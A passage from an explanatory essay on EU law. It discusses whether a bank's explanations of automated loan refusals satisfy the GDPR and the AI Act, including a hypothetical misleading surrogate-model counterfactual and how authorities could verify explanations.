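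The bank's explanation would be better if it listed the data used, stated the reference for its scores and offered several counterfactuals, including one for the postcode. It could still be incomplete under Article 86. If a loan officer made the final decision, the bank would also have to explain the role the forecast played in it, which neither the scores nor the counterfactuals can show.

### An explanation that meets the form of the law

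Suppose the bank writes its explanations with a simpler model that imitates the forecaster but ignores postcodes. The bank tells the applicant that spending €20 less a month would have been enough to avoid the refusal. This is false, because her forecast would still have been −€80. The explanation looks like what the law requires, since it is short, clear and specific to her. But it gives her no reason to suspect that her postcode mattered, so it does not help her contest the real reason for the refusal.

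The false explanation would breach the GDPR as the Court interprets it, because it does not describe the procedure actually applied, but such a breach can be hard to detect. CK had a clue because her very good score did not fit the refusal, which she would not have had if the false explanation had been consistent with it. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not give her an automatic right to other people's data, but an authority or court can examine it.

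A company can justify omitting the details of a calculation, because every concise explanation leaves something out and the Court itself rejected a full description of the steps. Those reasons don't justify omitting a factor that decided the outcome.

An authority with access to the bank's forecaster could check the counterfactual by rerunning the forecaster with the lower spending. The bank would need to have kept the applicant's data and the version of the forecaster used to refuse her, because a retrained one might give a different result. Importance scores are harder to check, because tests of faithfulness can disagree. Official standards may eventually set out suitable tests for the AI Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, and it concerns quality management.
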